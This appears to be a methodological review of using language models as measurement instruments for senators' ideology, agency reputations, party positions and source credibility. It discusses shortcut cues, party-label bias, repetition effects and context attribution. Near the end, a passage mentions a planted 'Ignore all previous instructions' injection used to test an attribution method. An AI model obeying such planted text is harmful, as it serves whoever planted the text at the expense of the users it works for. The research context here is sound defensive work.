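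Measurement error can also change the order of the coefficients. If the activists made errors twice as large, the news model's partial correlation with activists would fall from 0.58 to 0.37, and its partial correlation with votes would rise from 0.38 to 0.54. Votes would then look more important than activists, even though the language model hadn't changed. So the coefficient of 0.300 for donations in the senator study might mean that ChatGPT's answers depend little on anything that donors respond to, or that donations are a noisy guide to ideology once votes and activists are taken into account.

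The table from the senator study is good evidence that the model isn't simply copying a single existing scale, but it doesn't rule out that the model is copying several.

Imperfect agreement with existing scales does not rule out memorisation. Napolio (2025), in *Measuring Executive Agency Ideology Using Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to place US government agencies from 1949 to 2020 on an ideological scale. The scale correlated strongly with existing ones without replicating them perfectly, and he takes this as a sign that ChatGPT was not simply regurgitating them. But a model that had memorised those scales badly would produce the same result.

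### Gun votes and federal agencies

A scale with no published counterpart is harder to copy. Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT compare senators on their support for gun control, and checked the resulting scale against the senators' 2022 votes on the issue. The scale predicted those votes better than general ideology alone did. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the end of ChatGPT-3.5's training text, so that text can't have included the 2022 votes. ChatGPT's answers therefore contained information specific to guns. The training text could still have included earlier gun votes and the National Rifle Association's letter grades for politicians. The scale would predict the 2022 votes about equally well whether the answers depended on the earlier votes, the grades or press coverage of either.

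Wu took this approach further in the study of 123 federal agencies. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began mass layoffs of federal employees. Political scientists wanted to know whether DOGE had targeted agencies with a liberal reputation, but the best survey of those reputations dated from 2014, and the layoffs would have influenced the answers to a new one. Wu used three models released before the layoffs began. He gave each model 7,503 pairs of agencies three times and compared the resulting scales with the 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives.

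| | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small 3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 survey | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 | | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 3 | | | 0.92 |

These correlations avoid the senator study's problem with party labels, since agencies have no party label for the prompt to include. The scales from all three models also predicted which agencies had layoffs, after controlling for budget and number of staff.

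Mistral Small 3's and Phi-4's scores correlate more strongly with each other (0.92) than either model's do with the survey. Calculated from the table, their partial correlation with the survey held constant is about 0.77, and for the other two pairs of models it is about 0.6. So the models share a good deal that the executives' answers do not contain. It could be real information, such as changes in an agency's reputation after 2014 or a less noisy version of what the survey measured. It could also be shared error, because models from three companies that train on much the same web pages will pick up much the same mistakes. We can't tell which from the correlations.

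This is the central worry of *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026), which had a much larger panel of nine models from eight laboratories rate Middle Eastern and North African parties. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Gara takes this as evidence only that the ratings are reproducible, since models with overlapping training text can share a bias that no statistic computed from their answers will reveal. In an early pilot, having a model score the same items again from cited documents changed the ratings more than switching to a different model did. This would be expected if the models had learned similar things about these parties and the documents contained different information, but a pilot with one model can't establish that.

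Wu also had Llama 3.3 compare the agencies on how much people see them as producing or supporting knowledge. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health ranked near the top, and agencies with high scores were more likely to have layoffs even with ideology held constant. No earlier scale of this property exists, so the model can't have copied one, but Wu also has nothing to correlate the new scale with, which he accepts is a serious limitation. He also warns that a model may misplace agencies that its training text rarely mentions.

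### British MPs and foreign parties

Hanretty (2023), in *What does ChatGPT know about Conservative MPs?*, tried the same method within weeks on members of the British parliament, most of whom get far less coverage than US senators. The House of Commons has 650 members and therefore about 210,000 pairs. He first asked an older GPT-3.5 model without the chat tuning which of two MPs was more left-wing on economic issues, and it answered every question confidently. He then switched to ChatGPT, allowed it to decline, and restricted the task to Conservatives elected before 2019. He thought the option to decline made a big difference. He studies British politics professionally and would have found some of the pairs hard himself.

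About 18,000 comparisons produced a plausible ranking. Liz Truss and Liam Fox were near the right-wing end, and Robert Halfon, a trade union member, was near the left-wing end. The party's factions were also, on average, in the expected order, with the moderate One Nation group to the left of the European Research Group. Hanretty still decided not to use the scores, because ChatGPT appeared to have invented some of the reasons it gave.

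The ranking is doubtful even without the invented reasons. Hanretty checked the ten MPs at each end and the average for each faction. A model that relied only on a few famous names and published lists of faction members would pass both checks, yet its ordering of the obscure MPs in the middle could be close to random. The ranking of senators is less doubtful in this respect because it correlates with their votes within parties.

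Di Leo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the names and countries of parties in nine European elections between 1979 and 2019. The resulting scale agreed best with surveys of political scientists (0.78 for 2009), less well with surveys of voters, and least with codings of the parties' own manifestos. They conclude that the scale measures a party's reputation more than its policy.

That is plausible, and it fits the high figure for activists in the senator study. But the evidence for it depends partly on how manifestos are scored. When Di Leo and colleagues replaced the standard manifesto index with an alternative, keeping the same manifestos and the same GPT-3.5 answers, the correlation rose almost to the level found with the expert surveys. If a different scoring formula can close most of the gap, the gap is weak evidence about which texts the model relied on.

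They also looked for copying more directly than anyone else in this group of studies. They looked for the data behind their benchmarks in ten years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The data either could not be retrieved or were in a format that a language model couldn't parse. This makes it less likely that GPT-3.5 had memorised the datasets. But the experts' judgement could still have reached the model without their numbers, through encyclopedia articles that call a party "far-right" because the experts do.

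The results hold across models, at least among the better ones. In the same study, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model tested did better than GPT-3.5. Qwen 2.5 did about as well as the leading models, though some other open models did poorly. Wu notes that the senator comparisons have also been run on two Llama models.

A more recent test raises a different doubt about whether models can estimate distances at all. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea. The correct answers came from professional coders, who had recorded what share of each manifesto dealt with each issue. When the models had to choose which of four listed parties emphasized an issue most, they were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When they had to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right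 only 22.4% of the time. Always answering with the lowest level would have scored 37.9%.

The models could use the scale well, since accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt included the correct levels for all four parties. Their wrong placements still kept some of the correct order. In the 36 cases where a model's own placements put a single party on top, that party was the correct one 52.8% of the time, close to the 60.0% when the models were asked to compare the parties directly.

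The models may have more information about how far apart two senators are ideologically than about how much emphasis a manifesto gives to an issue, which is a narrower matter that ordinary text rarely states as a number. But a Bradley-Terry fit turns comparisons into numerical distances in either case. For the parties in this test, it would have produced a scale with exact-looking gaps even though the models mostly lacked information about the levels of emphasis.

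## Experiments on comparisons answered from memory

A senator's votes, press coverage and donors usually support the same conclusion about the senator, so correlations between scales can't separate their effects. Comparing rivers raises a simpler version of this problem. Famous rivers tend to be long, so a model that names the Nile over the Danube might be relying on length or on fame. But a researcher can look up rivers' lengths and choose pairs in which the more famous one is shorter.

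Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, used this approach with ten numerical attributes: river length, building height, mountain height, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, social media followers, the atomic number of elements and the heat of chilli peppers. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. As in the senator study, each prompt named two items without supplying evidence about them. Hardly any web pages compare most of these pairs directly, so the models could rarely repeat a comparison from their training text.

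For each attribute, the researchers took up to 1,000 of the most popular items and paired each one with two others, one from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half. They wrote twelve prompts for each pair, using three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller, each with the names in both orders.

They also asked each model for the numbers, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres. Comparing two stated numbers gives a second answer for the pair, and this answer was right much more often than the model's direct one. The smallest models barely beat chance when they compared items directly. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked pairs more accurately by their stated numbers than some much larger models did, yet did poorly on the direct comparisons. So a model can be able to state the facts that would settle a comparison and still give an answer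 that depends on something else. By the same reasoning, a model that can list a senator's votes may not use them when it compares her with a colleague.

### Balancing the cues

The researchers suspected three cues: popularity, measured by page views; order of mention; and word association. Word association is whether an item's name tends to appear in the same contexts as words like "tallest" or as words like "shortest", which they estimated from a separate, published set of word vectors. By that measure, the Red Fort in Delhi (33 metres) seems taller than the Colonius tower in Cologne (266 metres).

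In ordinary pairs, these cues often point to the right answer. The more popular of two countries had the larger population in 68% of pairs, and the more popular of two stadiums had more seats in 65%. The more popular of two chemical elements had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are more familiar. The cues also overlap. For example, Mount Everest is famous, and its name presumably often appears near the word "tallest".

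To separate them, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four yes-or-no facts about every question:

- whether the larger item was the more popular one
- whether it came first in the prompt
- whether word association favoured it
- whether the model's own stated numbers ranked the pair correctly

Four such facts can combine in 16 ways. For each wording of the question, the researchers found the rarest combination, drew the same number of questions from each of the other 15, and discarded the rest. In the balanced set, each fact is true half the time, whatever the other three are. Popularity therefore doesn't help predict the right answer, and an effect of word association can't be due to popularity. Balancing makes the sample much smaller. For one model, it left only 90 of 4,703 questions about countries.

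They measured each effect with a risk ratio, a statistic from epidemiology:

$$RR_F = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid F = 1)}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid F = 0)}$$

For popularity, $F = 1$ means the more popular item is the larger one. A ratio of 1 means popularity makes no difference to the model's accuracy.

| Feature | Risk ratio in the balanced set |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | Highest of the three cues in every model; almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
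| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own stated numbers | Grows with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest |

A ratio of almost 2 means that Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. In most of the small and mid-sized models, the order of the items mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right.

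The ratios for popularity are smaller, but they may matter more for a finished scale. Suppose a model answers 60% of the balanced questions correctly and has a popularity ratio of 1.2. It is then right 65.5% of the time when the more popular item is larger and 54.5% of the time when it is smaller. It therefore treats the more popular item as larger in 55.5% of pairs, although popularity doesn't predict which item is larger in these questions. A researcher can balance out the effect of order by asking each question in both orders. Repeating the questions doesn't remove the effect of popularity, which moves famous items in the same direction across thousands of comparisons. For senators, we don't know which direction that would be.

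Most models were also less accurate when the question asked for the smaller item, though the difference was negligible in Qwen3-32B. This is another reason for caution about the senator study's use of a different question for Republican pairs.

Risk ratios are a poor way to compare models. If a cue raises accuracy by ten percentage points, the ratio is 1.2 for a model that starts at 50% but 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. The balanced questions also differ between models, because each model outputs different numbers.

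### Cues that nobody measured

Order is the only cue in this study that the researchers could change directly. They could swap the Nile and the Danube in the prompt, but they couldn't change how popular either river was. To test popularity, they had to select suitable pairs, so other differences between popular and obscure items could still be responsible for its apparent effect.

They used E-values to check how serious this might be. An E-value is the risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the cue and the accuracy of the answers to explain the whole effect. The E-value for order in Qwen3-1.7B is 3.28. For popularity and word association it is only about 1.1 to 1.6, so a modest hidden factor could explain these effects.

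The result for the model's own numbers has a more specific weakness, because the balanced set does not hold constant the size of the gap between the two things compared. If one river is ten times as long as another, very rough numbers will rank them correctly, and so will a vague impression that one of them is big. The stated numbers and the direct answer would then tend to be right on the same pairs, even if the answer didn't depend on the numbers.

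Lehmann and colleagues did find that the gap between the model's two stated numbers matters. They looked at cases where the numbers and the cues favored different answers, and compared the answers that followed the numbers with those that followed the cues. In the models with about 1 billion parameters, the gap was about the same in both groups. At 32 billion parameters, it was 0.79 standard deviations larger when the answer followed the numbers. The researchers interpret this as good strategy, since numbers that are far apart are safer to rely on even if they are inaccurate. That may be right, but the analysis is only descriptive, as they point out, and large gaps could also make the direct answer easier for some other reason.

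### Predicting answers from the cues alone

The researchers also tried to predict each model's answers without using its knowledge of the quantities. They fitted a surrogate model, a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the language model will name the first item. Its only inputs are whether the first item is the more popular and whether word association favours it. A constant term captures any general preference for one position. They fitted the regression separately for each model, wording and attribute, and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting.

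This regression predicted the smallest models' answers better than the models' own stated numbers did. For the larger models, the stated numbers predicted the answers better, though the regression remained competitive.

The cues leave most of what determined the small models' answers unexplained. On average, the regression correctly predicted only 59% of Llama3-1B's answers and 60% of OLMo2-1B's, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It did better on some mid-sized models, reaching 70% for OLMo2-7B.

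A cue can also predict answers without affecting them. In these data, the more popular of two rivers is the longer one in 61% of pairs. A model that always answered from the true lengths would therefore name the more popular river as the longer one 61% of the time. A regression on popularity would predict that model's answers about as well as the actual regression predicts the answers of many of these models. The balanced set is much better evidence that popularity itself affects the answers.

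Lehmann and colleagues report that few answers disagreed with both the regression and the stated numbers, and take this to mean that the models rely little on other cues. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each question has only two possible answers. At least one of two independent coin tosses would match the model's answer 75% of the time.

In a more convincing test, the researchers took the answers that both the stated numbers and the regression had predicted, and asked the questions again with the names swapped. In almost every model, about 30% of these answers stayed the same even though the regression now predicted the other item, so they can't have depended on order alone. In the small and mid-sized models, many of the other answers changed with the order.

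### Answers with written-out reasoning

The three Qwen3 models in the study can write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers let them use up to 1,024 tokens to do so, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their agreement with their own stated numbers rose by nearly as much. The effects of all three cues in the balanced set became negligible in the two larger models, but order remained decisive in the smallest model.

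This suggests that researchers who use comparative prompts should have the model reason before it names a winner, because reasons listed afterward cannot affect the verdict.

Agreement with the stated numbers still fell well short of 100%, partly because the model could give different numbers in response to different prompts. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. In its written reasoning about which was lower, it gave 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly named Mount Davis. The study's measure counts that answer as contradicting the model's own knowledge, but it records only what the model states in reply to one particular prompt.

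### Party labels on identical statements

Because researchers can't sort political comparisons into right and wrong answers as they can with comparisons of rivers, they can instead keep a statement the same and change which party appears to be making it. If the model's judgement changes, the judgement depends on the speaker. The statement is in the prompt, but the model has to get what the party's name implies from its parameters.

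Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated an experiment that Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer had published in 2018. In the original, ten human coders judged whether 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral towards it. One statement reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and its labelled versions insert a party's name after "We". Each coder saw each statement in one randomly chosen version. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave every version to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, ran everything ten times, and kept each model's most common answer.

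| Label added | Change in "positive" answers | Change in "negative" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The label of the centre-right People's Party made the answers slightly more negative, but the effect was clear only after the researchers adjusted for differences between statements. The human coders had reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party, but not measurably to the two centrist parties.

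The models also seem to react more strongly than people, though the size of the gap depends on the calculation. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the Green label raised the probability of a "positive" answer by 22 percentage points among human coders and 45.6 among the models. The 45.6 and the 13.9 in the table describe the same answers. The 13.9 covers all 200 statements, many of which are plainly positive or negative whoever makes them. The 45.6 applies to a statement in the middle of the range, which the models would usually call neutral. According to the fitted coefficients, the label raises the chance that they call such a statement "positive" from about 14% to about 60%.

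Part of the contrast with people may come from random disagreement among the ten human coders, which dilutes the measured effect of a label. But the individual changes also differ. When the Social Democrats' label was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral answers to positive and none to negative. Human coders moved to positive and to negative about equally often, which looks more like noise than a reaction to the party.

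Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. For the Greens and the Social Democrats, the positive shift even grew. If a model can't disregard a party label on request, we should not assume that it can judge only by votes and statements, as the senator study instructed.

Relying on the party label is sometimes reasonable. Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that a promise to "take care of the situation with the immigrants" means something different from a Green than from a Freedom Party politician. The effect also depends on the topic. When they repeated the experiment with 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly about less divisive matters, they found no systematic difference between parties.

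However, the unlabelled version is not always a neutral baseline. In that second experiment, GPT-3.5 answered more negatively when the statement carried any party's label. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) found a similar effect when models played different groups of Spanish citizens and read the same posts under different party leaders' names. On a scale from −1 to +1, adding a name lowered support by 0.10 for Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 for Santiago Abascal of the radical right. Comparing Sánchez's name with no name would therefore show an effect of 0.10, while comparing it with Feijóo's would show almost none.

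Other studies suggest that models get the direction of a political cue right but exaggerate its size. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions of Democratic and Republican positions with survey data and found that they overstated the difference between the parties by more than human predictors did. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) studied how a news article's sentiment towards a topic affects whether the article seems left-wing or right-wing. Models and people agreed on the direction of the effect for partisan topics, but models without extra training on human judgements overstated it. If models similarly exaggerate the effect of party labels when they compare senators, they could place Democrats and Republicans too far apart.

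### Changing the politician's name

Even without a party label in the prompt, a well-known politician's name can reveal their party. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports, such as one about someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". Seven models classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral towards the politician. Across six languages, they produced nearly 25 million answers.

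The name should not affect the answer, because the researchers chose sentences that make sense with any politician in them. They measured how much the answers varied with the name by computing the entropy of the answers to each sentence, which is zero if every name gets the same answer and grows as the answers become more mixed. The entropy was above zero for every model in every language. On average, the models judged sentences more favourably when the politician named was from the left or centre, and less favourably when the politician was from the right or far right. These differences were greater in larger models.

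The researchers then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, but answers were still slightly more positive for women's names and less positive for Russian and other non-Western names.

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. The results with invented names show that the bias depends mostly on what the models have learned about these particular people, but that includes their fame, scandals and criminal trials as well as their party. The experiment would give the same result if the far-right politicians in the sample had received more hostile coverage for reasons other than their politics. Separating the effect of party from the rest would require something like the balanced set of rivers, with politicians of each party matched for fame and for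 how favourably the press covers them.

Even perfect matching would not show which texts taught the model to connect an attribute with the answer. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that models learn what a party label implies from the contexts in which the party's name appears in training text, but they accept that this is hard to check because so little is known about how the models were trained.

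## Experiments with documents placed in the prompt

When the evidence is in the prompt, a researcher can delete a document, repeat it or attribute it to another publisher, and see whether the answer changes. The party-label experiments did this by adding a single name. Other researchers have used whole documents that contradict each other, and prompts too long for anyone to guess which passage determined the answer.

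### Web pages that disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment of this kind on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions. The researchers then searched Google for pages on both sides and cut each page down to its most relevant passage, usually a few hundred words. They gave a model one passage arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", and told it to answer using only those texts. They tested every pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which the model gave that passage's answer.

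Neither a passage's readability nor the size of its vocabulary predicted its win rate in any of the five models, all from 2023. The best predictor was how closely the passage matched the question in meaning, as measured by a separate text-matching program, but this did not predict GPT-4's answers.

The researchers also changed the passages and ran the contests again. They had another language model add scientific references or further details, or rewrite a passage in more objective or more technical language. Research on human readers suggests that such edits make a text more credible. With the models, the edits left the win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. But the win rate rose substantially when the passage began with "The following text is about the question:" followed by the question.

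That last edit is the most informative because it adds no argument or fact. Some of the others are harder to interpret. Rewriting a whole passage in technical language changes much more than its tone, and the language model that rewrote it may have weakened the argument. One of the edits meant to increase relevance added a sentence stating the passage's position outright, which also made the answer easier to find.

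Recent models still often fail to acknowledge the disagreement in these passages. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave 100 of the questions, with their conflicting passages, to GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B. They split each response into single claims and had a language model check every claim against every passage. For each model, between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by at least one passage and contradicted by at least one other. Prompts that asked for a balanced answer changed this share by less than two percentage points, and one of them made Qwen3-32B slightly worse. The measure captures whether a response acknowledges disagreement, but not which passage had more weight.

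Wan and colleagues also removed the web addresses and publication dates, so a model often couldn't tell a government site from a personal blog. Their result is therefore about the style of a text and doesn't show whether the publisher's name matters.

### Naming the source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of a source's name alone. They used invented facts and sources because a model may have learned about real ones in training. They started from 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things in an existing dataset, each with a table of attributes. They then made copies of each table with a single value changed, which gave them 7,440 pairs of tables that contradict each other on one point. For example, one table might give a concert hall's capacity as 250 and the other as 280. When the prompt named no sources, all the models chose the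 altered value about half the time, so the changes had not made the tables less plausible.

The sources were of four types:

- newspapers, with names like "Herald" attached to a fictional town
- government agencies, such as the civil registry of a fictional place
- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505
- private persons with common American names

Schuster and colleagues gave these prompts to 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The model had to choose between two answers, A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. Their measure of source preference is the change in that probability once the prompt names the sources:

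$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives 60% to the first of two tables when neither has a named source. If a government agency is named above the first table and a social media user above the second, the model gives the first table 72%, so its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. If the order is reversed, the agency's table might go from 40% to 52%, also a 12-point increase. Subtracting the percentage given without sources removes the model's preference for the first position. The researchers then average the differences over all the pairs.

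This works less well for a model that almost always picks the first table. If the probability of that choice starts at 98%, naming the sources can hardly change it. The models with the strongest preference for one position tended to have smaller source preferences, so Schuster and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative.

All 13 models gave more probability to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available", even when the source was an unknown person. When both tables had sources, the models overall favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Unlike some of the news-summary verdicts that Qian and colleagues studied, no model's preferences formed a cycle, so a single scale fits the data well.

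All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people, women, and newspapers from the same place as the thing described.

Having only two options may have forced the models into a preference, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third, "Can't be answered". This is arguably the right answer when two tables conflict and no source is given, but eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% probability. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the most, at 59%. Naming the sources barely changed this probability in most models, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order as in the two-option test.

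Some evidence suggests a similar effect in closed models. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions together with evidence that always contained the right answer. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post or a private individual, but their answers did not always become more accurate.

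The fictional setting makes the result of Schuster and colleagues clear but limits how far it generalizes. They used English prompts, tables instead of articles, and answers without written reasoning, and the two facts were always equally plausible. Real newspapers also have political reputations, so someone who supplies two real profiles of a senator can't assume that the preference for "newspapers" holds equally for a left-leaning paper and a right-leaning one.

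### The same report twice

The models' ranking of source types was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a claim from the most favoured type, government, against one from the least favoured, social media, but repeated the social media claim or attributed it to more than one named source.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
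| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Most of the effect of an apparent majority comes from the repeated text rather than the number of witnesses. The first two rows both have two users against one agency, but their results differ. The first row's results are similar to those in the last row, where the second copy comes from the same user and so adds no evidence.

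Repetition also worked without any source. A table with no source, printed twice, usually beat a table with a named source printed once.

This matters when a prompt contains retrieved pages, because several of them may repeat one source. Dozens of local newspapers may print the same agency report about a senator, and many sites may copy a campaign's press release almost word for word. In these experiments, a copy shifted a model's answer nearly as much as a second source did. People have a related weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They judge a statement more accurate after hearing it a second time.

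Yuan and colleagues found that when several passages repeat a fact, deleting only one of them can also fail to reveal that the model depends on that fact. Many copies can therefore strongly skew an answer even when deleting any one of them seems to make no difference.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This instruction reduced the shift, but in most cases it did not restore the original order of sources.

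Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities for a prompt with a repeated table as the original model gives for that prompt without the repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6, when one table came from a government source and the other had no source. The model's ordinary preference for the government source fell less, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training used only newspapers and private persons as sources, so the change carried over to types of source that were not in the training data. The researchers don't know whether it would carry over to realistic documents.

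Deleting the duplicates would have been simpler in these experiments. Deletion is harder with real documents, where two articles can share half their sentences. It can also be wrong, because if two reporters independently find out how a senator voted, the second report is additional evidence.

### Judgments of credibility asked for directly

Researchers can ask a model which sources it rates highly instead of going through thousands of conflicting tables to find out. Schuster and colleagues asked questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?", followed by the names of a fictional newspaper and a fictional person. They tested 15 contrasts between kinds of source in each of 13 models, for a total of 195 cases.

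In 139 of these, the model's preference was in the same direction both times but significantly stronger when it was asked directly than when it was given the tables. In 38, both preferences were significant but in opposite directions. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but rated older people as more credible when asked directly.

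The stronger preferences are not surprising, because a direct question is only about credibility, while a prompt with tables also contains the facts and their order. The reversals are more serious for anyone using the direct question as a shortcut, because it would have given the wrong direction of preference in roughly one case in five. The models also agreed with each other more in their direct answers than in their behaviour (0.77 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a survey of their stated judgments would make them look more alike than they are.

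Wan and colleagues had found a similar gap. They showed their models one passage at a time and asked them to rate how convincing it was from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated little with how often the passages won.

### Scoring the passages behind one answer

All of these experiments average over many prompts. Finding out which of twenty tweets in a prompt led to one particular verdict requires context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by fitting a surrogate model to the effects of deleting random parts of the prompt.

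The method takes the model's answer as given and splits the supplied text into passages, usually sentences. It then goes through these steps:

1. Toss a coin for each passage, and delete the passages that come up tails.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt, and compute the probability $p$ that it would give the original answer. The model doesn't have to write anything new, because one can read off the probability of each token of the old answer in turn and multiply them.
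3. Convert the probability to log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Repeat this for, say, 32 random deletions.
5. Fit a linear model to the results:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ stayed in the prompt and 0 if it did not, $d$ is the number of passages, and $b$ is a constant. The coefficient $w_i$ is the passage's score. The method uses log-odds, which can take any value, because a straight line fitted to probabilities could predict impossible values below 0 or above 1.

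When there are more passages than runs, ordinary regression has no unique solution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use the LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This method assumes that only a few passages matter, which was usually true in their data. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With 32 runs, the regression identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, so a linear model was adequate there.

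The scores measure how much a sentence contributed to the answer, which is different from whether it supports the answer. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer because of it, the sentence gets a high score, even though it doesn't support the answer and a conventional citation would leave it out.

To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less probable the answer became. They also tested how well the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. They ran these tests on Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With only 32 runs per answer, the method matched or beat scores based on attention, on gradients, on similarity of meaning, or on deleting each sentence in turn. Simply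 averaging attention worked almost as well on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini, and a researcher wouldn't know in advance how well it would work on a given model.

The method also did well in cases where the passage responsible for the model's answer was known. When someone had planted an instruction such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the supplied text and the model followed it, the method gave that passage the highest score more than 95% of the time. But such an instruction is unusually easy to identify, because it determines the answer almost by itself.

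### A worked example with two passages

The scores become harder to interpret when two passages can replace each other. Suppose the prompt contains two articles, A and B, which report the same liberal vote by Markey. The log-odds that the model names him are as follows:

| Passages in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability | Prediction of the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 0.225 |
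| Only A | 1.0 | 73% | 0.775 |
| Only B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.775 |
| Both | 1.1 | 75% | 1.325 |

Either article nearly settles the matter, and the other then adds little. Adding A raises the log-odds by 1.0 if B is absent and by 0.1 if B is present. When all four combinations appear equally often, the linear fit gives A the average of these two effects, which is 0.55, and it gives B the same. (The LASSO penalty would shrink both numbers slightly.)

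But removing one article from the full prompt makes a difference of only 0.1, which lowers the probability of "Markey" from 75% to 73%. Someone who reads the score of 0.55 as "the answer depends this much on article A" would expect the probability to fall to about 63%. The score is a correct average over prompts that mostly differ from the one she used.

The fit does get the total right. It predicts that removing both articles lowers the log-odds by 1.1, and that is what happens. It just can't describe how the articles work together, because very different patterns give the same two coefficients:

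| How the articles work together | Neither, one, both | Score of each | Loss if one goes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can replace each other | 0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Each adds separately | 0, 0.55, 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| The answer needs both | 0, 0, 1.1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | +1.1 |

The interaction in the last column is the effect of the two articles together minus the sum of their separate effects. A regression with an extra term for the pair would estimate it. With 20 tweets, though, there are 190 pairs, and 32 runs are too few to estimate all their interactions unless nearly all of them are zero.

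A researcher can still detect the problem from the errors in the linear fit. The fit misses all four values by 0.225 in the first pattern and by 0.275 in the last, but matches the middle pattern perfectly. Checking the fit on deletions not used to produce it is therefore worth a few extra runs. If it predicts them badly, she can take the two or three highest-scoring passages and run every combination of keeping and deleting them, which takes four or eight runs and does not assume linearity.

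It also helps to separate necessity from sufficiency, which a single score combines. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a passage necessary if the answer becomes much less probable without it, and sufficient if the answer stays probable with only that passage left. Article A is almost sufficient, because the log-odds are 1.0 with it alone and 1.1 with the full prompt. It is hardly necessary, because removing it lowers the log-odds by only 0.1.

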